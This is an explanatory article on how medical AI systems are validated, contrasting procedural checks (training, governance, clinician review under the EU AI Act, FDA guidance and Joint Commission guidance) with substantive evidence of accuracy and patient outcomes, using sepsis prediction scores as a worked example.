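# Procedural and Substantive Validation of Medical AI, Including the Training of Clinicians

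## What is checked when a medical AI system is validated

Validating a medical AI system means establishing that clinicians can safely use it on patients. A hospital can check that it has introduced the system properly, or that the system's outputs are right and patients do better when clinicians use it. People who work on medical AI disagree about how much of each kind of check a hospital needs. Much of the disagreement concerns the training of clinicians and what it can show about whether an AI output is safe to act on.

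For example, a hospital may be about to start using a warning score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics is associated with fewer deaths, so an early warning is useful. Every 15 minutes, the software uses each patient's electronic record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, doctors and nurses see an alert.

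Before it starts using the product, the hospital could confirm that the product has any regulatory clearance it needs, that a committee has approved it, and that everyone on the wards has completed AI literacy training. This training teaches clinicians what AI tools can do, where they fail, and how to use and check them. The hospital could write a rule that a clinician must look at each alert, and may reject it, before anyone starts treatment. This is called clinician review, or having a "clinician in the loop". The hospital could also run the score on last year's patients, whose diagnoses it already knows, and count how often the score was right.

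Once the system is in use, managers could keep the training register up to date and audit whether clinicians record a reason each time they override the AI's recommendation. They could also compare the alerts with the illnesses patients turned out to have, or compare deaths on wards with and without the score.

### Procedural and substantive checks

Procedural validation checks that people introduced the system, and now use it, by the right steps. It covers clearance, approval, training registers, documentation and the review rule. Substantive validation checks that the outputs are correct or that patients do better, for example by counting correct alerts or comparing deaths. A substantive check requires a reference standard, the best available account of the true answer, against which to score the output. An auditor needs no such standard for a procedural check, and can confirm that all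 400 nurses on a list took a course without knowing whether any alert was right.

Evidence on the same subject can be procedural or substantive, depending on what people measure. Attendance at a training course, for example, is a procedural fact. If researchers show trained and untrained clinicians the same wrong AI outputs and count how many each group rejects, they have substantive evidence about the course.

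This distinction is an analytic one rather than a regulatory one, and in practice both kinds of check appear on the same list. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, Deepti Pandita of UC Irvine Health in California described evaluating each candidate tool for regulatory compliance, data privacy and "real-world performance". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, also mixes the two in its April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. The draft's heading "deployment verification and validation" covers both making sure that site staff had adequate training and running the device on the site's own past data.

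### Related terms

Health researchers have drawn a similar distinction since the 1960s. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting in which care is given, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how the institution is run. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor ordered the appropriate tests and had good grounds for the diagnosis. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in recovery, restored function or survival.

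Donabedian observed that assessors like structure because the information is concrete and easy to get, but that the link between structure and process or outcome is "often not well established". He called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but listed their drawbacks: many things besides care affect them, some take decades to appear, and assessors cannot tell from a bad result which step went wrong.

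In this scheme, training registers and committee approvals are structure, and clinician review is process. The accuracy of an AI output is harder to classify. Donabedian saw care as a chain in which each intermediate end is a means to a further one, and he classified checks on intermediate ends as process. A correct sepsis alert seems to be an intermediate end, but it counts as substantive here because nobody can establish that the alert was correct by inspecting the steps that led to it.

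In one of Donabedian's examples, a hospital's pathologist had reported hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the samples surgeons took of that lining. The researcher Paul Lembcke found that the true figure was between five and eight per cent. Donabedian remarked that a physician can reason soundly whether or not the underlying data are valid. A gynaecologist at that hospital could have followed every proper step and still treated many healthy women. AI systems now often provide the findings that a pathologist would have provided, so clinicians who rely on them face the same risk.

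Structure and process can still be useful measures. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, summarises Donabedian's later framework as measuring the elements of structure or process "with proven connections" to the outcomes of interest. By that rule, a training register is good evidence of safety if someone has shown that training makes clinicians safer users of AI, and weak evidence otherwise.

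Engineers and device regulators have a vocabulary of their own. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) divides the clinical evaluation of medical software into three questions:

- **Valid clinical association:** does the kind of output the software gives have an accepted link to the condition in question?
- **Analytical validation:** does the software turn its input into accurate, reliable and precise output?
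- **Clinical validation:** does using that output achieve the intended purpose, in the target patients, in the course of care?

The close equivalents in European Commission guidance are scientific validity, technical or analytical performance, and clinical performance. The US Food and Drug Administration had issued the 2017 text as its own guidance but withdrew it on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

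Validation terms vary by field. For wearable sensors, *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) starts with verification, a bench test of whether the sensor captures its signal properly. Analytical validation then tests the algorithm that turns the signal into a measurement such as heart rhythm. Clinical validation shows that the product acceptably identifies or predicts a patient's state in a defined population. The framework excludes clinical utility, which is whether using the product improves health. By contrast, IMDRF's 2017 definition of clinical validation includes a positive impact on health. A vendor could therefore call a product "clinically validated" in Goldsack's sense without any evidence about patient outcomes.

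The word "validation" sometimes refers only to procedure. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* notes that people in the pharmaceutical industry may use it to mean compliance with "good practice" rules for trials, factories and laboratories. A buyer told that a tool is "validated" therefore has to ask what was checked.

### What a training record leaves open

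Three measures describe how accurate a yes-or-no alarm is. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Nurses notice this measure on the ward because it is the chance that a flagged patient is really ill.

Suppose the hospital runs its tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease, and suppose that sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90%. The tool finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Of the 950 patients without the disease it wrongly flags a tenth, which is 95. Clinicians therefore see 135 alarms, 40 of them true, and the positive predictive value is 40/135, or about 30%. In general:

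positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, which is 5% in the example. At that prevalence, healthy patients outnumber sick ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. This is why a tool that handles most patients correctly can still be wrong in seven out of ten alarms.

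These numbers would be the same if every clinician in the hospital had completed the training. Even with a training completion rate of 100%, a hospital could be using a tool with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 70%, which would find 20 of the 50 patients, miss 30 and raise 285 false alarms.

| 1,000 patients in each case | Have the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Staff trained |
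|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as first described | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 100% |
| A much worse tool | 50 | 20 | 30 | 285 | 7% | 100% |
| The first tool, on lower-risk patients | 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% | 100% |

The best argument for training is that it might change what clinicians do with the alarms. A nurse who has learned that most alarms are false will examine the patient before calling for antibiotics. But someone has to measure the 30% figure before anyone can teach it, and even a well-trained nurse gets no alarm for the 10 patients the tool misses.

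The software company Epic released a sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on admitted patients in which the score had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Any of those hospitals could have had a complete register of clinician training while using a tool that performed this poorly.

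### How an accurate tool can still do harm

A tool with good accuracy figures can still give mostly false alarms if the disease is rare among the patients it is used on. The last row of the table shows the first tool on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but only 7% of alarms are true, and 99 people may get antibiotics or blood tests they did not need. The mistake is the staff's use of the tool on the wrong patients rather than a fault in the software, and training and a clear policy on use could prevent it.

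Clinicians may also start ignoring the tool's alarms. *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023), by a joint focus group of the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, warns that models tuned for high sensitivity can cause this by raising too many false alarms. If clinicians in the invented hospital end up acting on one alarm in four, about 10 of the 40 patients the tool finds will get early treatment. If the hospital dropped its nurses' regular sepsis checks when the tool arrived, patients could be worse off than before.

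The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. IMDRF warns in its 2026 draft that this bias may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing or early use.

Financial incentives can also pressure clinicians to follow an AI's recommendations. ITU gives the example of an insurer that pays only when the treatment matches the AI's recommendation. Even if the software is accurate and the clinician is formally free to reject its output, the payment rule makes rejecting it expensive.

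### The ladder of substantive evidence

Substantive evidence comes in grades, and each rung of the ladder deals with a doubt that the one below it leaves open.

**Accuracy on held-out data.** A developer sets aside part of its data, trains the model on the rest, and tests it on the part set aside. Health Education England's *evaluation and validation*, guidance for National Health Service staff, lists this internal validation as the first stage of evidence. Holding data back matters because a model can memorise the answers to cases it has seen and then fail on new patients. Even a properly run internal test has limits, because the developer chose the test cases and they usually come from the same hospitals as the training data.

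**External validation** tests the system on patients from places or periods that did not supply its training data. Epic has since replaced its sepsis score with a second version, which three hospitals in the Boston area ran in silent mode in 2024, meaning that the software calculated scores but clinicians never saw them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues compared those scores with what happened in 31,951 hospital stays, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the score gave warning of 650 cases, a sensitivity of 62%, typically about two hours before onset. It gave no warning before onset in the other 399. Specificity was 87.6%, and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one.

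Results also differ from place to place. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same product on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, after the model had been tuned to each system's own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. A hospital that used another's threshold could therefore catch a very different share of sepsis cases. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them in-house.

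Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, says hospitals should test an AI system on representative data of their own. The CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European market, does not guarantee that the system will work well on a given hospital's patients, equipment and examination protocols. The test can be smaller if a similar hospital with the same equipment has already done one, but it should be larger if the system will act with a high degree of autonomy.

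**Tests of clinicians using the tool.** Unlike the two lower rungs, these tests involve a clinician making a decision. IMDRF separates external validation of a model from clinical evaluation of the whole device, with its intended user and workflow, and asks manufacturers of decision-support tools to consider studies of "the human-AI team". Researchers can run such a study under controlled conditions using vignettes, which are written patient cases. They give some clinicians the AI's advice and others none, make the advice wrong in certain cases, and count correct decisions in each group. The method shows whether clinicians catch the tool's errors, though a doctor reading a case at a desk has more time and fewer interruptions than one on a night shift.

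**Trials with patient outcomes.** These trials measure what happens to patients, such as death, complications or readmission, rather than the accuracy of a reading. In a randomised trial of the sepsis score, researchers would switch on the alerts for randomly chosen wards or patients and compare deaths between those with alerts and those without. Donabedian worried that many things besides care affect outcomes, but random assignment should balance those things between the groups. His objection that an outcome does not show where the fault lies still holds. If the trial found no benefit, its organisers would need the results from the lower rungs to tell whether the score was inaccurate, clinicians ignored it, or treatment came too late to help.

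### Risk scores, image readers and language models

The ladder is the same for all medical AI, but some kinds of tool are much harder to move up it.

Risk scores, like the sepsis tool, predict a future event. Evaluators can wait to see whether it happens, but they must decide what counts as the event. Tuttle and colleagues counted sepsis as starting once clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics and a simple organ function score had worsened by two points. Their reference standard therefore depends partly on what clinicians suspected at the time, and they accept that it may have missed some cases.

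When a tool scores patients repeatedly, the evaluator's choice of what to count can also decide whether it looks excellent or close to useless. Most evaluators use only each patient's highest score, taken from the hours before sepsis for those who develop it and from the whole stay for those who do not. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 on the Boston data. The AUC measures how well a score ranks patients who will fall ill above those who will not; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every true one. When they also muted alerts for eight hours after each alarm, much as hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53, with the same software and patients.

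Image-reading systems look for disease in X-rays, scans or slides. They are the easiest to check because the picture does not change. Evaluators can give the same thousand mammograms to several tools and several radiologists, and use biopsies or later follow-up to determine many of the correct answers. Accuracy in use is harder to check. Scanners and protocols differ between hospitals, and ITU expects senior radiologists to overrule the software more often than junior ones, though not always correctly. Testing the software alone therefore does not measure the accuracy of a department that uses it.

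Assistants based on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that responds to text with text, are the hardest to validate. ChatGPT is built on such models. A clinician may ask an assistant to summarise a record, draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. IMDRF lists reasons these models are difficult to evaluate: their output varies, it depends on how the user phrases the request, and it can include hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The makers of general-purpose models have also typically not trained them on data representative of the patients in question. Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated for a summary because they require a yes-or-no answer and a known truth. A summary may also omit the patient's penicillin allergy even though every sentence in it is correct. Evaluators therefore have to decide first what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.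 Clinicians may then use the assistant for tasks that nobody tested.

### Four views of what medical AI needs

Clinicians, regulators and researchers disagree about which of these checks should matter most. Advocates of procedural validation want hospitals to focus on how they introduce and use AI, through training, governance and clinician review, and many laws and hospital standards take this approach. Advocates of substantive validation want evidence that a system's answers are right and that patients benefit. Few tools can offer this evidence because outcome studies are scarce. Others would test the clinician and the AI together, because patients receive their joint decision. The most permissive view is that a system with strong enough test results should be allowed to operate autonomously, meaning that its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing it first.

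## The case for validating how AI is deployed and used

Supporters of procedural validation mostly accept that accuracy matters. They argue that a hospital has more control over how its staff use an AI system than over how the system works inside, so it should check how they use it. Lawmakers in the European Union and hospital accreditors in the United States have written rules along these lines, several of which changed in 2026.

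### Harm that comes from use

Software that performs well in a laboratory can fail in a clinic because of how people use it. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google (2020) observed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand using a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In earlier tests, its accuracy had been close to that of specialists. But nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as ungradable. Patients with ungradable images then had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Further testing on clean images would not have revealed this problem. Health Education England cites this work as evidence that a product can pass internal and external validation and still perform poorly in a clinic.

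Supporters argue that if harm comes from how AI is used, someone has to govern that use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight as a safety layer that an organisation has to design. The organisation names the people who will oversee the system, trains them, and gives them the time and power to step in.

Their example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist corrects errors in one patient's report, and a senior radiologist audits diagnoses across many patients. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, which is a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes the system less accurate than it was in testing. A compliance officer can order the developers to retrain the model. This is much stronger than requiring a busy doctor to click "accept", because people who audit many cases can see patterns that nobody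 could see in a single scan.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), Olga Tzortzatou Nanopoulou of the Nanopoulos Foundation in New York discusses three well-known failures: a sepsis score that performed poorly at standard thresholds, an algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used cost to predict need, and a cancer system that reportedly gave unsafe treatment advice (its maker, IBM, disputed parts of the reporting). She argues that the organisations had done risk assessments, obtained ethics approvals and documented their protocols, but that the people in charge did not know how to judge whether the systems worked. She calls this "compliance without understanding" and presents the link between poor AI literacy and failure as a hypothesis to test.

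Her cases support training less directly than she suggests. The sepsis score and the cost-based algorithm gave poor outputs no matter who used them. Better-trained managers might have asked for a local test before buying, and better-trained doctors might have noticed the pattern sooner. In both cases, training could have helped by prompting somebody to check the outputs.

### Too many outputs to test in advance

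A sepsis score has a single use, but a hospital that gives its doctors a general-purpose LLM cannot list in advance everything they will ask it to do.

Suppose the hospital tries anyway. It identifies 30 tasks in each of 20 specialties, which makes 600 uses, and wants to know the error rate for each. If the true rate is around 5%, the number of graded answers it needs to estimate that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

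n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

For 600 uses, that comes to about 274,000 answers. At five minutes each, grading them would take 13 clinicians a year of full-time work. The vendor may well replace the model before they finish, and the new version could make different mistakes.

Supporters conclude that someone who knows the patient and can recognise a bad answer has to check the AI's output at the moment of use. They argue that advance testing therefore cannot replace clinician training and review.

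The arithmetic is right, but the hospital could still get a fair estimate of the overall error rate by drawing 456 answers at random from everything its doctors asked last month. That sample would include too few examples of rare uses to reveal a dangerous error rate in them. If one question in a hundred concerns drug doses for children, for example, the sample will contain only four or five such questions. A hospital could therefore measure the common uses and rely on its clinicians for the rest.

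Reviewing an LLM's work can also be hard. To check whether a summary has left anything out of a 400-page record, a doctor has to read the record, which the summary was meant to avoid. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings effective oversight may not be humanly possible.

### Trained people and untested methods

Medicine has long relied on licensed people to use things that nobody has fully tested. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, for a condition the regulator never assessed. Surgeons modify their techniques without asking a regulator for clearance, and doctors act on advice from colleagues whose accuracy nobody has measured. Society manages the risk mainly by regulating the practitioners, who must train, pass exams and work under supervision early in their careers, and who can lose their licences. Supporters of procedural validation ask why a diagnosis suggested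 by software should face a harder test than one suggested informally by a colleague, when the same doctor decides what to do with it.

Licensing, however, depends on extensive measurement. Examiners give candidates questions with known answers and fail those who get too many wrong, and senior doctors spend years checking trainees' decisions on real patients. No comparable examination exists for the use of AI. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou reports that no validated instrument measures clinicians' AI health literacy. The most familiar questionnaire on digital health skills, eHEALS, dates from 2006 and has eight items. It records how competent people feel, and people consistently overestimate their own competence. A hospital can give its staff a certificate to use AI, but it has no accepted way to find out whether they can use it competently.

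A fault in a widely used model can also reach patients at hundreds of hospitals on the same day, whereas a colleague's bad habit affects that colleague's patients. Not all clinicians accept the comparison between AI and a colleague. Those whom Health Education England interviewed thought AI used in patient care should meet the same standards of evidence as drugs, including randomised trials.

### The process-validation rule in manufacturing

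Medical device manufacturers also have to vouch for products they cannot check individually. For example, they cannot test whether a packed syringe is sterile without opening the pack, which ruins it. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, requires a manufacturer to validate any process whose output cannot be or is not verified afterwards, so that faults would show up only in use. The manufacturer must show that the process consistently achieves the planned results.

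The United States had its own version of the rule, 21 CFR 820.75, which applied when later inspection and testing could not fully verify a process's results. On 2 February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its quality regulation with a reference to the ISO standard, so clause 7.5.6 now applies in the United States too.

The parallel with medical AI is appealing. Nobody can verify every answer an LLM gives, so on this reasoning the hospital should validate the process around the answers by qualifying its staff, fixing a procedure and controlling changes. Clause 7.5.6 requires qualified personnel, but it also requires acceptance criteria, records, rules for when to validate again and, where appropriate, statistical techniques with a rationale for sample sizes.

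How well the parallel holds depends on what manufacturers do when they validate. One common method for sterilising with ethylene oxide gas works as follows:

1. The manufacturer places strips carrying a million highly resistant bacterial spores among the products.
2. It runs the steriliser for half the normal exposure time and then tries to grow bacteria from the strips.
3. If nothing grows, half a cycle has cut the number of spores by a factor of about a million, or 10⁶.
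4. A full cycle should therefore cut it by 10¹². Starting from 10⁶ spores, the expected number of survivors is 10⁶ / 10¹² = 10⁻⁶, which is a one-in-a-million chance that an item is not sterile.

Inspecting finished syringes could not give the same assurance at a reasonable cost. If a tester finds no failures in n items, the failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in a million, the manufacturer would have to test about three million syringes without finding a failure, and the testing would destroy them all.

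After the spore test, the factory can release each batch based on its records of time, temperature, humidity and gas concentration. These records are procedural evidence, and they are good evidence because the test showed that the recorded settings kill spores.

A hospital's training register lacks that backing. To follow clause 7.5.6 in spirit, the hospital would decide in advance how many errors it could accept, then show that trained clinicians using the tool under its review rule stay within that limit. It could plant known wrong outputs in a set of test cases, much as spores are placed in a steriliser to test it, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught enough, the register would be useful evidence about later staff who took the same course.

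Clinicians also vary more than gas does. A reviewer who catches most errors at ten in the morning may catch fewer at four the next morning. The hospital would also need to repeat the exercise when the vendor changes the model. The manufacturing rule is still useful to supporters because it shows that an organisation can responsibly stop checking every output if it has first measured what its process produces.

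### Literacy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. A hospital is usually a deployer. Three of the Act's articles closely match what supporters of procedural validation want.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including a general-purpose chatbot that a hospital gives its staff. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their staff already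 know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. A new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

The lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller companies. That reasoning is understandable for a small firm that uses AI to draft advertisements. But for a hospital, the change removes the only phrase that might have required someone to check what staff had learned.

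Even under the stricter wording, organisations needed little proof of compliance. In its 2025 answers to common questions, the Commission told them to record the measures they took but did not require external certification, according to the National Law Review. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* adds that organisations did not have to issue training certificates either. The Commission expected a programme, at a minimum, to give a general understanding of AI and to take account of the organisation's role and the risks of its systems. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the Commission's advice that users of high-risk systems might need additional measures. The amended article requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance.

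Article 14 concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes medical AI if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
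- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

A provider could cite its interface, instructions and training material as evidence. The article requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy that requirement, and the article does not specify how many bad recommendations overseers should be able to catch.

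The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's own duties. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a contributed article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises deployers to have evidence of how each system is "used, monitored, logged and escalated".

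Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes triage of emergency patients. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit some duties, including those in Article 14, where device law already gives equivalent protection.

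A separate bill to simplify device law could exempt medical devices from these requirements. It would move devices to Section B of the Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission could then restore particular requirements through further legislation. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify devices, notes that lawmakers considered moving devices to Section B during the 2026 negotiations but decided against it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will vote on the bill in December 2026.

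### Decision support a clinician can review

US law goes further in regulating software less when clinicians can review it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

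The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends plain-language labelling that covers the intended patients, the inputs, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The revision relaxed the agency's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

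A developer can therefore point to its product's intended use, design and labelling to argue that the product qualifies. If the argument is right, the FDA does not examine the product's accuracy before sale. The developer also does not have to show that doctors open the explanation, or that those who read it reject wrong advice more often.

It is reasonable to rely on a doctor to check the recommendations of simple software. If a program recommends a drug because a published guideline recommends it for patients over 65 with a certain blood result, a doctor can check the age, the result and the guideline in a minute. An LLM can also cite a guideline, and the doctor can check that the citation is real and relevant. But the model may not have based its answer on that guideline, and the doctor cannot see which facts in the record it did not use.

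### Guidance for hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. This voluntary guidance recommends that hospitals address governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

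A hospital could show much of its compliance with the guidance through documents, including a policy, committee minutes, a reporting route and a list of staff trained for their roles. Quality monitoring and bias assessment require more than documents. The guidance encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to monitor its performance after installation, more closely when it affects clinical decisions. It does not set a maximum error rate, so two hospitals could follow it conscientiously and accept tools with very different error rates.

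In the British guidance, Health Education England asked what would justify a health worker's confidence in an AI system, and answered mostly with evidence about performance. Beyond a developer's internal test, it lists external validation, local validation where existing evidence may not apply, prospective clinical studies, and continued monitoring.

Its interviewees reported that few products offered to the health service had got far down this list. Vendors tended to present regulatory certificates as proof that a product worked. Buyers and academics called this inadequate for algorithms used in clinical decisions, since the UK rules at the time did not require prospective studies or independent external validation. Companies answered that randomised trials cost too much and take too long. Health Education England last reviewed the page in April 2023, so its account of the rules is old,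 but it shows that an inquiry into confidence can lead to questions about evidence.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | What could count as proof | Must the hospital measure an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff's AI literacy | Records of training and other measures | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from 2027–28) | A design that people can oversee and override | Interface, instructions, documentation | No; the duty falls on the provider |
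| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from 2027–28) | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs, incident reports | Named staff, logs, monitoring records | Not expressly |
| FDA decision-support guidance | A basis that clinicians can review | Intended use, design and labelling | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Governance, training, monitoring, reporting | Policies, registers, monitoring results | Encouraged, with no set limit |
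| Health Education England | Evidence in several stages | Validation results and clinical studies | Yes, where local validation is needed |

### The objection that nobody has to count errors

A hospital could meet most of these duties without learning how often its AI is wrong. The invented hospital could meet them while using the poor sepsis tool. Article 26 would require it to suspend the tool if it had reason to think the tool presented a risk. But the less a hospital compares alerts with diagnoses, the less likely it is to find such a reason.

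Procedures can also make people less careful. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once a human is watching. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

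Supporters reply that hospitals can concentrate on use because other parts of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to achieve appropriate accuracy and declare it in their instructions. This division of labour works if the declared accuracy holds at each hospital. A hospital would be unwise to assume it does, because Epic's second sepsis score needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems.

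The stronger argument for procedural validation is that measurement achieves little without procedure. Someone has to keep the logs needed to calculate an error rate, and someone with the authority to switch the tool off has to receive the result. A hospital with no governance might run an excellent test, file the report and carry on as before. Clinicians are also already using LLMs, and a hospital that waits for trials before writing any rules leaves them to work out safe use for themselves, when it could start training and review within a week.

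That is a good argument for having the procedures, but they show that patients are safe only if trained reviewers catch enough errors, which researchers have begun to test. Gaube and colleagues accept a similar standard in their own definition, where they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A hospital with complete training records but no data on errors or harm cannot yet tell whether its oversight meets that definition.

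## The case for validating the system's answers and their effect on patients

Supporters of substantive validation want data on errors and harm before patients depend on a system. Regulators already judge drugs this way. They ask for trials even when a company has a flawless factory and a persuasive theory of why its drug should work.

People who favour validating the system's answers and their effect on patients have good historical reasons. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence. They were properly trained and followed the accepted procedure, but it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that doctors hoped would protect them. The organisers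 stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

### Tested accuracy and explanation

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this reasoning to AI. Many of the most accurate systems are black boxes, meaning even their designers cannot say why an input produces a given output. Some critics wanted doctors to use simpler models that people can follow, even if those models are less accurate. London replied that doctors often rely on things they cannot explain. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium treats mood disorders.

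London's argument depends on how well causes are understood in a field. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough that a good explanation of a bridge's design is strong evidence that it will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their makers had reasons to expect success. In medicine, then, a careful test of results is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain them. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because staff can follow its reasoning will miss some diagnoses it could have made.

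London did not think a good accuracy score justified every use of a system. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks it had been tested on, and he wanted hospitals to adopt it only after prospective trials had compared it with standard care.

A neural network described by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows why the limit matters. It predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The forecast was accurate, but a doctor who used it to choose whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replied that the network could forecast deaths under usual care, but that nobody should use it to decide who needs care. In this case, inspection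 found the problem for less money than a trial would have cost. London's rule works only if somebody tests the decision that doctors will actually make.

The comparison with lithium also holds only for AI systems that have been tested in trials of their own. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which opposes straightforward uses of black-box systems, considers the reply that an AI trained on a huge data set has at least as good a basis as lithium has in its trials. That reply goes too far, because a randomised trial compares similar patients who did and did not get the drug, while hospital records show only which things tended to occur together.

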